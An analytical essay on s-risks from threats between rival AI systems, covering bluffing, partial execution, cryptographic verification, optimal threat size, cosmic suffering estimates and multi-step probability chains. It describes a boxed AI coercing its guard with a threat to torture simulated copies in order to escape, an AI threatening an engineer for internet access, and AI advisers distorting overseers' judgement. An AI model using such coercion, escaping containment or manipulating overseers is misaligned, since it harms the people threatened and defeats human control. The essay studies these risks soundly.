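Stuart Armstrong described an early version of this threat in *The AI in a box boxes you*, a thought experiment from February 2010. An AI confined to a computer can talk to its guard, Dave, only through a text terminal. It says that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and put them in the situation he was in five minutes ago. If a copy then refused to release the AI, it would torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

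If the copies exist, they vastly outnumber Dave, and he can't tell from his experience whether he is one of them. The philosopher Adam Elga had already argued that someone who learns he has an exact duplicate should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. On this view, if the duplicate will be tortured unless it surrenders, the person should surrender. But Dave has only the AI's word that it can make copies.

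The post drew 391 comments, according to the index *ai boxing containment*. Many readers said they would press the reset button, and that an AI able to simulate them would know this. Others doubted that an AI could copy someone's mind after a typed conversation, though it might be able to simulate people roughly like that person. One reader pointed out that since Dave can't check whether the AI is torturing anyone, it might as well lie. Another thought that after a refusal the AI would do better to use its limited processing time on its next attempt to escape.

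Armstrong also considered an AI that Dave knows to be trustworthy by design. Dave can therefore rule out a bluff, but rival systems would seldom have such a guarantee about each other.

### Why bluffing would be cheaper

Suppose A would use 5 units of computing power to run the suffering minds, but only 0.1 units to produce an imitation that B can't distinguish from them. The sceptic's argument then goes as follows:

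1. B refuses, and A wants B and any onlookers to believe that it has carried out the threat.
2. The imitation convinces them just as well and saves A 4.9 units, so A uses it and nobody suffers.
3. B can foresee this, so it expects no harm from refusing.
4. A can foresee B's refusal, so it has no reason to make the threat.

Even a threatener that cares about its reputation only needs to appear to follow through.

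The argument works only if B is almost certain that A would fake the suffering. Suppose five in every hundred threateners would create real suffering, because they hate the target or have committed themselves to running the real program. If B can't tell which they are, it should give in to all hundred, since 5% is above its 2% threshold. But giving in rewards bluffing, which attracts more bluffers. Once bluffers outnumber real threateners by more than 49 to one, B should refuse everyone, including the few who will carry out the threat.

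Ransomware gangs already bluff in a similar way. They encrypt a victim's files and often threaten to publish sensitive data they claim to have copied. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) examined 452 attacks recorded by the Dutch police and a security company. In about half of them, the researchers couldn't tell even afterwards whether the criminals had taken any data. Their model suggests that criminals will tend to claim they took data whether or not they did.

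These gangs have stayed in business despite bluffing. In cases where the researchers were fairly confident about what had happened, 37.5% of victims paid if the criminals had taken data and 28.9% paid if they hadn't. But many victims pay to recover their encrypted files, so these figures don't show how well an unverified claim works by itself. In two of the negotiations the paper describes, the victims doubted the claim but paid because they lacked adequate backups. In two others, the victims doubted it and refused to pay, and the criminals published nothing.

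### Proving a threat by starting it

A threatener that nobody believes has a reason to prove itself, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions carrying out part of the threat as one way to show commitment. Some ransomware gangs publish a small part of the stolen data for this purpose. A threat that is hard to check could therefore cause suffering that an easily verified one would not.

Suppose B thinks there is only a 1% chance that A would create the minds, and refuses. A then runs a tenth of them, using half a unit of computing power, and B's estimate rises to 10%. The remaining suffering would be as bad for B as losing 450 units, so B now gives up the 10 units, which leaves A 9.5 units better off. The threat has succeeded, but only after causing suffering that B considers as bad as losing 50 units. If the full threat were to create 10¹⁶ suffering minds, even a sample of one in a million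 would contain ten billion.

A small sample is better evidence that A can carry out its threat than that it will, because a bluffer would also give up half a unit to gain 10. If a bluffer has to give up as much as anyone else to make a demonstration, only a demonstration that takes at least 10 units would deter bluffers, and then A would gain nothing from it either. A might instead create the suffering in stages, adding more after each refusal.

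Proof can also backfire. One ransomware victim saw a list of the stolen files, decided they weren't important and refused to pay, so the criminals published them. Another victim had backups but paid after seeing such a list, because it included customers' data.

A company can recognise its own files, but B could not recognise a sample of suffering minds in the same way, because it would receive only data from A's computer, which A could have faked. So carrying out part of the threat is most useful to A if B can somehow check the computation but still doubts that A would follow through.

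Little analysis of this has been published. Baumann gives partial execution only a few words, and most discussion of bluffing about simulated minds is in forum comments. Nobody seems to have built a model comparable to the one for ransomware, so there is no good estimate of how often doubt would prevent suffering and how often it would provoke a demonstration.

### What could a mathematical proof show?

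Cryptographers can verify a computation without trusting whoever ran it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces the other that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. An AI company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and attach to each answer a proof that it matches what that model would produce. A could similarly publish a fingerprint of its simulation program and prove that a record of the minds' activity was consistent with that program.

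Such proofs still take a great deal of computation for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about two months. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that splits the work into smaller pieces and merges their proofs. It can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the proof's size and checking time don't grow with the model. But generating the proofs remains the bottleneck. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that for leading models the extra computation is still orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

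Superintelligent systems could presumably do better, and they wouldn't have to prove everything. A could commit to a complete set of records and let B choose a few at random for A to prove. If half the records were fake, ten random checks would all miss the fakes only about once in a thousand tries. But A would need genuine records for nearly all the minds before B chose. If A could get those only by running the simulation, a reliable check would require the suffering B wanted to prevent.

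B could check A's preparations with much less harm than a demonstration would cause. A could show B the program without running it, and prove that A's hardware was powerful enough by running a harmless program of the same size. A could also let B inspect the mechanism that committed it to carrying out the threat if B refused. These checks might remove the need for a demonstration, but they would also make the threat more effective. Clifton warns that more credible commitments can increase the losses from conflict.

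A proof can establish that an output is consistent with the declared computation without establishing how much computation took place, as Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. Even if B could confirm every step of A's computation, it would still need a theory of which calculations involve suffering.

### Would the program suffer?

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out four conditions for suffering proposed by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. A system must be conscious, have a model of itself, and have states that feel bad. It must also be unable to recognise that model as a model, which Metzinger calls transparency.

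Researchers can't yet establish the first of these conditions for any AI system. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combined many indicators of consciousness with expert judgments and found the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) concludes that nobody can currently be objectively certain whether an AI has experiences. Some theorists think consciousness depends on biology, so no program could have it, while others think the right computation would be enough.

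This uncertainty weakens a threat without necessarily defeating it. If B puts the chance that A's program could suffer at 10%, the threatened harm falls from 500 units to an expected 50. A could restore the original pressure by threatening to create ten times as many minds, but it would then lose 50 units instead of 5 if it carried out the threat. A could expect to gain from making threats only if fewer than 17% of targets refused, down from 67%. For a threatener that would lose almost nothing by creating minds, the extra loss would hardly matter.

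Running more copies of a program doesn't make B any surer that they suffer. If computers can't be conscious, even a trillion copies would feel nothing. B might therefore ignore any threat involving programs that it considered very unlikely to be conscious, however many copies A promised to run. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, explains why such a cutoff is hard to apply. Estimates of the probability that an AI is conscious have such a wide margin of error that nobody can say with confidence whether it falls above or below the cutoff. He doubts that better tests will solve this, because consciousness resists scientific explanation.

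McClelland suggests asking whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which he considers an easier question. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks don't have the cells needed to distinguish colours, so we can answer no without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, B could inspect A's program and rule out suffering if it found no such states. This test can expose some imitations, but a program that has these states might still feel nothing.

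A would threaten to run whichever program B is most likely to believe can suffer, perhaps a detailed simulation of a human brain, and wouldn't care whether it really does. If B believes that only living things can be conscious, no program would convince it, and A would have to threaten animals or people, which it probably couldn't multiply as quickly as software.

### Should the target look at the evidence?

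One reader of Armstrong's post asked why anyone would bother to verify a threatener's commitment, since the target would be better off if the threatener couldn't commit. Someone replied that the threatening AI might already have committed to punishing anyone who refused to inspect its code. The reader then asked how the target would know about that commitment without inspecting the code.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an updateless agent might choose to ignore any evidence that made a threat more credible. If A knew that no demonstration would change B's answer, it would have no reason to give one. As with any refusal policy, the danger is that A may have committed itself to the threat before it learned of B's policy.

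Asking for proof is riskier, because it can mean promising to reward a threatener for creating some suffering. Another of Armstrong's readers proposed telling the AI to torture him for one minute by means that a boxed computer couldn't have. If it succeeded, he would know that he was a simulation and would let it out. To avoid encouraging such demonstrations, B could say in advance that it will consider only harmless evidence, or none at all.

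### Delay and distance

A threatener cannot carry out part of its threat now if it can act only in the distant future. Baumann gives the example of an AI that wants an engineer to connect it to the internet. It threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later manages to take over the world some other way. Once it had taken over, it would have no reason to harm him, so Baumann doubts that it could make the threat credible. The engineer could also shut it down, although it might warn him that a later version of itself would carry out the threat.

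Distance makes a threat harder to check and to punish. Suppose A threatens to create suffering minds in a colony 500 light years from B. B's refusal takes 500 years to arrive, and any evidence that the colony has carried out the threat takes another 500 to come back. A mathematical proof would be as easy to check after crossing that distance as before. But if B then sends a fleet at half the speed of light, it arrives 1,500 years after the minds began to suffer. B couldn't stop the colony in time, and the prospect of punishment so much later might do little to deter it.

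Distance also makes bluffing easier, since B would have to wait many centuries for an inspector's report. The same doubt about whether the minds are real can protect a threatener that does create suffering. A could tell B that the minds were real and B's allies that they were imitations, and the allies might then hesitate to punish A.

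## How large could a carried-out threat between rivals be?

Sceptics can argue that even a system that does create suffering minds would limit their number. A threatener with a capable rival needs resources for its defences and its own goals, and suffering minds contribute to neither. A larger threat also takes more computing power to carry out and gives the rival more reason to disrupt it. On this view, no threatener in a serious contest would devote most of its territory to suffering, however badly the negotiations went.

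### Why a threatener might hold back

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) pointed out that a promise has to be kept when it works, but a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. If a threat were certain to work, its size wouldn't matter. The risk of having to carry it out gives the threatener a reason to keep it moderate.

He illustrated this with a small model. Suppose A gains 1 unit if B gives in, gets nothing if B refuses and A does nothing, and loses 5 if it punishes B. Compared with giving in, B gains 1 by refusing if A does nothing and loses 9 if A punishes it. Suppose also that 20% of threats fail whatever their size, perhaps because B misunderstands them. Threatening certain punishment is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 to A, so A would do better to make no threat. But B prefers giving in whenever the chance of punishment is above 10%, and a threat just above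 that level is worth about 0.7 to A.

A could get the same result by threatening a guaranteed punishment a tenth of the size. Schelling treats the two threats as interchangeable in this model, and their average harm is the same. But the greatest possible harm is larger when the threat is a 10% chance of the full punishment, because the threatener must be ready to inflict all of it.

The risk of accidents is another reason for restraint. A watchdog that is quick to bite trespassers may also bite passers-by, and a system set up to create suffering might start by mistake even after the target has given in. On the other hand, a more harmful threat may be easier to prepare than a milder one. Schelling notes that a grenade may be cheaper than tear gas, and a program that copies suffering minds without limit might likewise be simpler to set up than one that stops at a chosen number.

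### The best size for a threat

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* applies similar reasoning to extortion. A larger threat makes refusal worse for the target but also raises the threatener's possible loss. Baumann therefore doubts that extortionists would always choose the largest threat available, and asks for a better formal account of how they would choose.

A larger threat can extract more from a rival, but carrying it out uses more resources. Suppose B can hand over at most 100 units of computing power, and A would use s units to carry out its threat against B. B is willing to hand over 100 × s / (s + 1) units, which rises quickly at first as s grows and then levels off. A demands that amount, but B refuses 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to the threat's size. A's average gain is 80% of the amount demanded minus 20% of s.

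| Units A would use | Payment A demands | A's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 39.8 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 65.7 |
| 19 | 95 | 72.2 |
| 100 | 99 | 59.2 |
| 400 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

The best size for the threat is 19 units. If A owned 1,000 units, it would put less than 2% of them at risk, and threatening to use 400 would be worse than making no threat.

Changing the assumptions can make the best size larger or smaller. In the last column of the next table, one unit of suffering is the amount that one unit of computing power produces in the original example.

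| Change to the example | Units A would use | Suffering if A follows through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19 | 19 |
| For each unit it uses, A loses 3 more because its defences are weaker | 9 | 9 |
| B can prevent half of the suffering | 26 | 13 |
| B refuses only 2% of the time | 69 | 69 |
| B cares 100 times as much about each mind | 2 | 2 |
| Each mind takes a hundredth of the computing power | 2 | 199 |

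Defence and disruption reduce the harm, as the sceptic expects, and so does a target that cares more, because a smaller threat is then enough. But superintelligent systems would probably be better at predicting refusals and at running minds efficiently, and both make the best threat more harmful. In the last row, A uses about a tenth as much computing power as before but creates ten times as much suffering.

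These results also depend on A choosing the size of threat that benefits it most. A threatener that hated B, or had committed itself carelessly, might make a much larger threat. The calculation limits the size of the threat only relative to what is at stake. If B could hand over 100 galaxies instead of 100 units, and the amount it was willing to give up rose in proportion, A's best threat would use 19 galaxies.

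### One ten-thousandth of everything

If a threatener controls 1% of the resources within reach of a spacefaring civilisation and uses 1% of its share to carry out a threat, the threat takes up one ten-thousandth of the total.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the total computation available in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in *How big is the cosmic endowment*. He imagined surrounding every reachable star with solar collectors that power computers for as long as the star shines. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, gives his result as at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives at about 10²⁷ operations each. One ten-thousandth of the total would support 10⁵⁴ lives, or 10⁵⁶ years of experience, since he assumed that each life lasts 100 years.

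For comparison, *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived. At 50 years each, which is probably too high, they lived 5 trillion years in total.

An s-risk also has to exceed animal suffering. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes a deliberately high estimate of 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at any one time. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, so this is equivalent to 10¹⁴ human brains. Over a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, that makes 10²³ brain-years. Even if every animal had been in agony all its life, the 10⁵⁶ years of suffering caused by the threatener would be 10³³ times as much.

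Counting the chemistry inside every living cell hardly changes the comparison. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that all life on Earth has performed between 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵² elementary operations, most of which have nothing to do with brains. A chemical reaction isn't equivalent to a computer operation, but the threatener would have 10⁸¹ operations, at least 10²⁹ times as many.

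The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- **No competitors in space.** Bostrom assumed that no alien civilisation had claimed any of the stars. A reader of his passage argued that expanding aliens might leave humanity with a much smaller share, and another suggested dividing by 1,000.
- **Very efficient computers.** The machines would operate close to a known physical limit on how little energy a computation can use. Bostrom nevertheless considered his total a lower bound, partly because computers could do more with the same energy once the universe had cooled.
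- **Minds like ours.** Each simulated mind would take as much computation as Bostrom assumed for a human brain, and would be able to suffer.
- **Suffering in proportion to neurons.** An insect would suffer far less than a person, but not zero.

Even if these assumptions together overstated the result by a factor of 10²⁴, the suffering would still be a billion times the animal total. But if no computer program can suffer, the simulated suffering would be zero, and the threatener would need living victims. Newberry estimates that the Sun's energy could support about 20 quintillion biological people. One ten-thousandth of that is 2 quadrillion, or 20,000 times as many people as have ever lived. If generations of that size suffered for 5 billion years, their suffering would be a hundred times the animal total.

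A threatener could use a tiny share of its resources and still cause astronomical suffering, even if happy minds used most of the rest. Forethought worries that the suffering from even a small share could outweigh most of the good in the future, but whether it would depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness.

### From one planet to a galaxy

A conflict might begin long before anyone has settled another star. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates how much computing different amounts of energy could support at roughly the efficiency of 2026 hardware. He gives the results in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ operations per second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. He doesn't claim that a computer this fast would have a mind.

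The table applies the one-in-ten-thousand share to his totals. This assumes that each brain-equivalent could run one suffering mind and that all the energy in the last three rows goes to computing. The last two columns show how long it would take to match the 5 trillion years of human life and the 10²³ brain-years of animal life.

| Available computing | Brain-equivalents | One ten-thousandth | Time to match human total | Time to match animal total |
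| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI computing in 2030, upper projection | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 500 million years | 10¹⁹ years |
| All the sunlight reaching a planet | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 50,000 years | 10¹⁵ years |
| A whole star | 3.8 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 41 seconds | 26,000 years |
| A galaxy | 4 × 10³³ | 4 × 10²⁹ | Under a second | 8 seconds |

The sceptic has a strong case about early conflicts. Even if a threatener used all of a planet's computing power for suffering, the suffering would take 100 billion years to match the animal total. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems by visible traits such as agency and personality, without assuming that they are conscious. If 5 billion of them were in agony, their combined time in agony would take 1,000 years to match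 the total length of all human lives. That would be an atrocity of unprecedented scale, but it would not be an s-risk unless it continued for an extremely long time or spread into space.

Early conflicts could still lead to astronomical suffering later, because a commitment made during one could bind much more powerful successors. If the commitment set the punishment as a percentage of a system's resources instead of a number of minds, the punishment would grow with the system's power.

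With one star, the threatener would cause more suffering than the human total almost immediately, but would exceed the animal total only if the suffering lasted tens of thousands of years. With a galaxy, it would exceed both totals almost immediately.

### How long would the suffering last?

Alice's button does all its damage at once, but suffering minds need energy for as long as they run, so a threatener has to decide how long to run them as well as how many to run. Using one ten-thousandth of a star's output for an hour would create about 90 times as much suffering as if every human life so far had been spent in agony, but less than a hundred-millionth of the animal total. Continuing for the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left would create nearly 200,000 times the animal total.

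A threatener that only wanted B's resources would have little reason to continue for that long. Once B could no longer hand over resources, or had shown that it never would, each further year of punishment would use energy and gain nothing from B. Reputation might justify carrying on for a while, but if a million years of punishment didn't impress a rival, a billion probably wouldn't either. An endless punishment would therefore most likely result from a commitment that nobody can cancel.

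A threatener might make such a commitment if it cared less about the distant future than its target did. Suppose A gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, while B weights all years equally. Using one unit of computing power every year for 5 billion years would then seem to A about as bad as using 100 units for one year. To B, the longer punishment would be 50 million times as bad as the shorter one. A could choose a much shorter punishment if that was enough to make B give in, but setting an end date would save almost nothing by A's weighting.

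The target could also try to end the punishment by force. On a single planet, it might reach the computers within hours. If it had a 1% chance of destroying them each year, the suffering would last 100 years on average. Rescue takes much longer between stars. In the earlier example of a colony 500 light years away, B's fleet arrived 1,500 years after the suffering began. By then, a colony using one ten-thousandth of a star's output would have caused suffering equal to about 6% of the animal total and a billion times the human total.

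Greater distances could make rescue impossible. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a civilisation spread across many stars would contain so many independent actors that preventing disasters would require an extremely effective system of government. A commenter on the essay adds that in 100 to 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off our galaxy and its neighbours from everything else. Nobody outside could then stop a punishment still running there. Newberry estimates that most star formation in our galaxy will end about 10 trillion years from now, so the punishment could have energy for trillions of years after the cutoff.

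Competition probably makes the worst outcome much less likely, because a threatener that used most of its resources to create suffering would give up its own goals and expose itself to attack. But keeping the harm below an s-risk would take far more restraint. On Bostrom's figures, the threatener would have to use less than one part in 10³⁷ of all reachable resources to stay below the animal total. Interstellar rivals would have little reason to make their threats that small unless the target would give up almost anything to protect a comparatively tiny number of minds.

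## How probable is the whole chain of events?

A threatener that controls many star systems could cause astronomical suffering with a tiny share of its resources. But several things have to happen first, and sceptics argue that multiplying their probabilities gives a very low number.

### Six steps

The chain can be divided into six steps. Each needs a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have already happened.

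| Step | What has to happen | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Several powerful AI systems have conflicting goals | One system may dominate |
| 2 | One makes a serious threat, or their commitments clash | Capable agents can bargain, and refusal can deter threats |
| 3 | The threat is to create suffering | Many rivals wouldn't care, and a surrogate goal could attract the threat instead |
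| 4 | The target refuses | Threateners avoid targets they expect to refuse |
| 5 | The threatener follows through | It may gain nothing by doing so, or it may fake the suffering |
| 6 | The suffering is astronomical | A smaller threat may work as well |

The condition "given the earlier steps" can greatly change a step's probability. Suppose 90% of AI systems would refuse any threat, but threateners can usually tell which ones. Most threats then go to the other 10%, and perhaps only one threatened system in ten refuses. The right figure for step 4 is then 10%, and using 90% would make the chain look nine times as likely as it is.

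To see how sensitive the result is, suppose all six steps have the same probability. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Probability of each step | Probability of the whole chain |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 53% |

Doubling the probability of each step in a six-step chain from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the whole chain 64 times as likely. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which of those two numbers is closer to the chance that, for example, a superintelligent threatener follows through. Two careful people could therefore disagree modestly about every step and reach very different conclusions.

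In a related debate, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) multiplies rough probabilities for the steps that might lead to sentient AI in the near future. One set of inputs gives about 2% and another about 22.5%.

A single very strong reason for doubt, though, can lower the chain's probability as much as several moderate ones. If five steps stay at 0.6 and one falls to 0.01, the probability drops from 4.7% to 0.08%. Halving all six would lower it to 0.07%.

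### Steps with a common cause

Multiplying the average probability of each step gives the wrong answer if one cause makes several steps likely at once. Reckless design is an obvious candidate, because developers in a hurry might build systems that are spiteful, commit themselves too early and predict their rivals badly.

Suppose designs are reckless in a fifth of possible futures, where each step has a probability of 0.8, and careful in the rest, where each step has a probability of 0.2. The average probability of each step is 0.32, and multiplying the averages for all six steps gives 0.11%. But the chain's true probability in this example is about 5.2%, nearly 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the reckless futures, where the chain is completed 26% of the time.

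Conditional probabilities would have avoided the mistake, because each step that goes badly is evidence that the next one will too. Once the first step has happened, the chance that the designs are reckless rises from 20% to 50%, which raises the probability of the second step from 32% to 50%. The probability of the sixth step, given the first five, is almost 80%.

This example is probably too pessimistic, since recklessness is unlikely to affect all six steps so strongly. For instance, whether the target cares about suffering depends on other things. If recklessness affected only three steps and the other three each had a probability of 0.32 in every future, the chain's probability would be about 0.36%, which is still more than three times the result of multiplying the six averages.

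Some steps may also make others less likely. A target that cares intensely about suffering is more likely to face a threat to create it, but it has more to lose by refusing. Suppose half of all targets care intensely, and they face this kind of threat 80% of the time and refuse 20% of the time. The other half face it 10% of the time and refuse 70% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives a 20% chance that a target both faces such a threat and refuses, but the real figure is 11.5%. Correlation can therefore make the chain more or less likely, although a shared cause such as bad design seems more worrying because it could affect more of the steps.

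### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016, Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. Someone lists many stages that an outcome supposedly requires, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination.

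By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of the six hurdles. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports. One surprising result doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance should happen occasionally. The markets' figure is stronger evidence against it, because a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and the original 50% for each later hurdle did not allow for that.

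Yudkowsky thinks people struggle to make this adjustment even when they know they should, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one. He also thinks they overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Avoiding extreme probabilities means that adding stages automatically lowers the total. Someone who gives every stage 0.7 gets 34% with three stages, 12% with six and 1.4% with twelve. A sceptic could easily split "the threatener follows through" into having the ability, keeping the will, avoiding interference and choosing not to fake it.

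Of all his examples, Yudkowsky was most scornful of the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he saw no other plausible route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. But he conceded that his first version included so many categories for "other" causes of failure that these alone implied a 75% chance of failure.

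Kaufman still defends the method. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. Breaking a plan into steps also makes people notice what could go wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that critics can dismiss an estimate by calling it a fallacy, without finding an error in it. Another comment quotes a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used this approach all the time.

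Kaufman has the better case on the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and a long list of stages is a problem only if the numbers are wrong. A useful check on the six steps above is to estimate the same chain in two steps, using the probability that rivals come into destructive conflict and the probability that, if they do, the conflict causes astronomical suffering. If the two-step answer is much higher, at least one set of numbers needs rechecking.

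Researchers have had this dispute about AI risk too. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader who thought the report's estimate of about 5% was far too low suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy explained part of the disagreement. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related criticism of how the report divides up the risk. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could instead ask what must go right for the world to become safe. The reviewer thinks this approach may push estimates down.

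The probability that a threat between AI systems leads to astronomical suffering depends on whether preventing it takes every safeguard or just one. Suppose there are four safeguards, such as good bargaining, credible refusal, surrogate goals and restraint by the threatener, and each works 80% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance of failure is 59% when all four are needed and 0.16% when any one is enough. For a single threat, the second case is closer to the truth, because a working surrogate goal or a threatener that backs down would prevent the suffering on its own. This favours the sceptic, but the safeguards probably wouldn't fail independently, since two systems that can't verify each other's commitments might be unable to use several of them.

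### Other routes to the same result

The six steps describe only one way for conflict to cause astronomical suffering. A threatener might create suffering as a demonstration before the target has answered, or carry out the threat by accident after the target has agreed to the demand. A spiteful system might cause suffering without making a demand at all. The six-step figure is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from conflict, if the numbers in it are right.

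A demonstration, for example, replaces refusal and follow-through with a single step. Five steps at 0.3 each give a probability of 0.24%, about three times that of the original chain. But 0.3 may be too high for the last step here, since a threatener would have little reason to make a demonstration astronomically large.

Risk analysts can draw such alternatives as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster. The chapter *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys how researchers estimate existential risks, including with fault trees, opinion polls and simplified models, and finds benefits and limitations in each method.

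Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues more broadly that s-risks could come about in many ways, so avoiding them means avoiding every one. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, industrial animal farming on a cosmic scale would still be a danger. DiGiovanni describes a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values but make an error that leads it to increase suffering. OpenAI once had a minor accident of this sort, when a bug reversed a language model's training goal and it learned to produce outputs that people rated poorly.

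These are good reasons not to dismiss s-risks as a whole, but they add nothing to the probability that conflict causes one.

Adding up routes can make the estimate too high, just as multiplying stages can make it too low. People who dislike very small probabilities may give 2% to any scenario that sounds possible. Ten independent scenarios at 2% each give an 18% chance that at least one happens, and the total keeps rising as a worried person thinks of more.

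### Many encounters over a long future

An unlikely event becomes likely if it has enough chances to happen. If each encounter between rivals has probability p of ending in disaster, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first step, that the future contains several powerful systems with conflicting goals, is settled once, not at each encounter. Suppose it has a probability of 0.3, and each of the other five steps has a probability of 0.3 in every encounter. If the future does contain such systems, the chance of disaster per encounter is then 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

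| Number of encounters | Chance of at least one disaster |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 30% |

This is a serious reply to anyone who finds 0.07% reassuring. The total probability can't exceed 30%, the chance that rivals exist at all, but it gets close after a thousand encounters.

However, it is doubtful that the outcomes of different encounters are independent. DiGiovanni points out that the first system able to defeat its competitors and lock in its goals could determine what happens for a very long time. Rivals might also agree on a lasting treaty or jointly build a successor. In any of these cases, later encounters would go much like the first.

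Suppose that in nine out of ten futures with rivals, the systems have found a permanent way to avoid disaster, while in the tenth each encounter carries a 2.4% risk of one. The average risk per encounter is still 0.24%, but the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 encounters is only 3%, compared with 27% before. This is because the disasters are concentrated in the bad futures, which would have about 24 each. Correlation between encounters therefore makes it less likely that any disaster happens, even though correlation between steps can make a single chain much more likely.

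The number of encounters that matter may also be small. A conflict can cause astronomical suffering only if a threatener has enormous resources, and a few systems might hold nearly all resources. If those systems are light years apart, each round of negotiation could take centuries. The systems might also learn from early clashes that were too small to count as s-risks.

### Would alignment prevent unwanted conflict?

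AI developers are already working on intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their overseers want. Most people don't want their AI to start a catastrophic war, so successful alignment might make the whole chain very unlikely without any special work on threats.

Clifton and colleagues argue that technical work on AI conflict can make a difference only if two conditions hold. AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid conflict even though it destroys things of value, and intent alignment must be either insufficient to prevent that conflict or unnecessary for reducing it. Separate work on conflict would be pointless if aligned systems would avoid every unwanted conflict and nothing could be done about misaligned ones.

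Unwanted conflict here means conflict resulting from decisions that none of the systems' human overseers would endorse after proper reflection. Two things have to go wrong for two aligned systems to end up in such a conflict. First, a system must lack some ability needed for cooperation, or misunderstand what its overseers want from a negotiation. Second, its overseers must fail to stop it, although an aligned system should normally consult them before doing anything irreversible. If the first failure had a probability of 20% and the second a probability of 10% given the first, the combined probability would be 2%.

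Consultation might fail because a catastrophe leaves the overseers unable to answer. It might also come too late, if a system has already adopted a design that prevents it from making credible promises or revealing private information safely. Or AI advisers might gradually distort the overseers' judgement, so that they approve decisions they would once have rejected.

Clifton and colleagues also think developers might reduce conflict between misaligned systems by avoiding training that rewards spite. This could work even if nobody can predict what goals the systems will have, but developers have to do it early, before a system learns to behave well just to get through training.

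One objection is that aligned AI assistants could do this research later, and much faster than people can now. Clifton and colleagues accept that researchers should leave some questions to these assistants, but note that AI could become incorrigibly misaligned before it can help. They assume that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high enough to be worth studying, and ask what else would have to be true. They don't try to show that such conflict is probable.

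Intent alignment would not prevent a conflict that the overseers wanted. DiGiovanni warns that progress in alignment could help malevolent people use powerful AI to cause s-risks. Alignment might also make the third step more likely, since a system that shares its overseers' concern about suffering is easier to threaten with suffering. But DiGiovanni also thinks a misaligned AI might be especially willing to start a destructive conflict. Alignment would probably reduce the overall risk if it came with good judgement about bargaining, but it doesn't make every step less likely.

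### Published estimates

No published estimate seems to cover the whole chain. Most quoted figures are for "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

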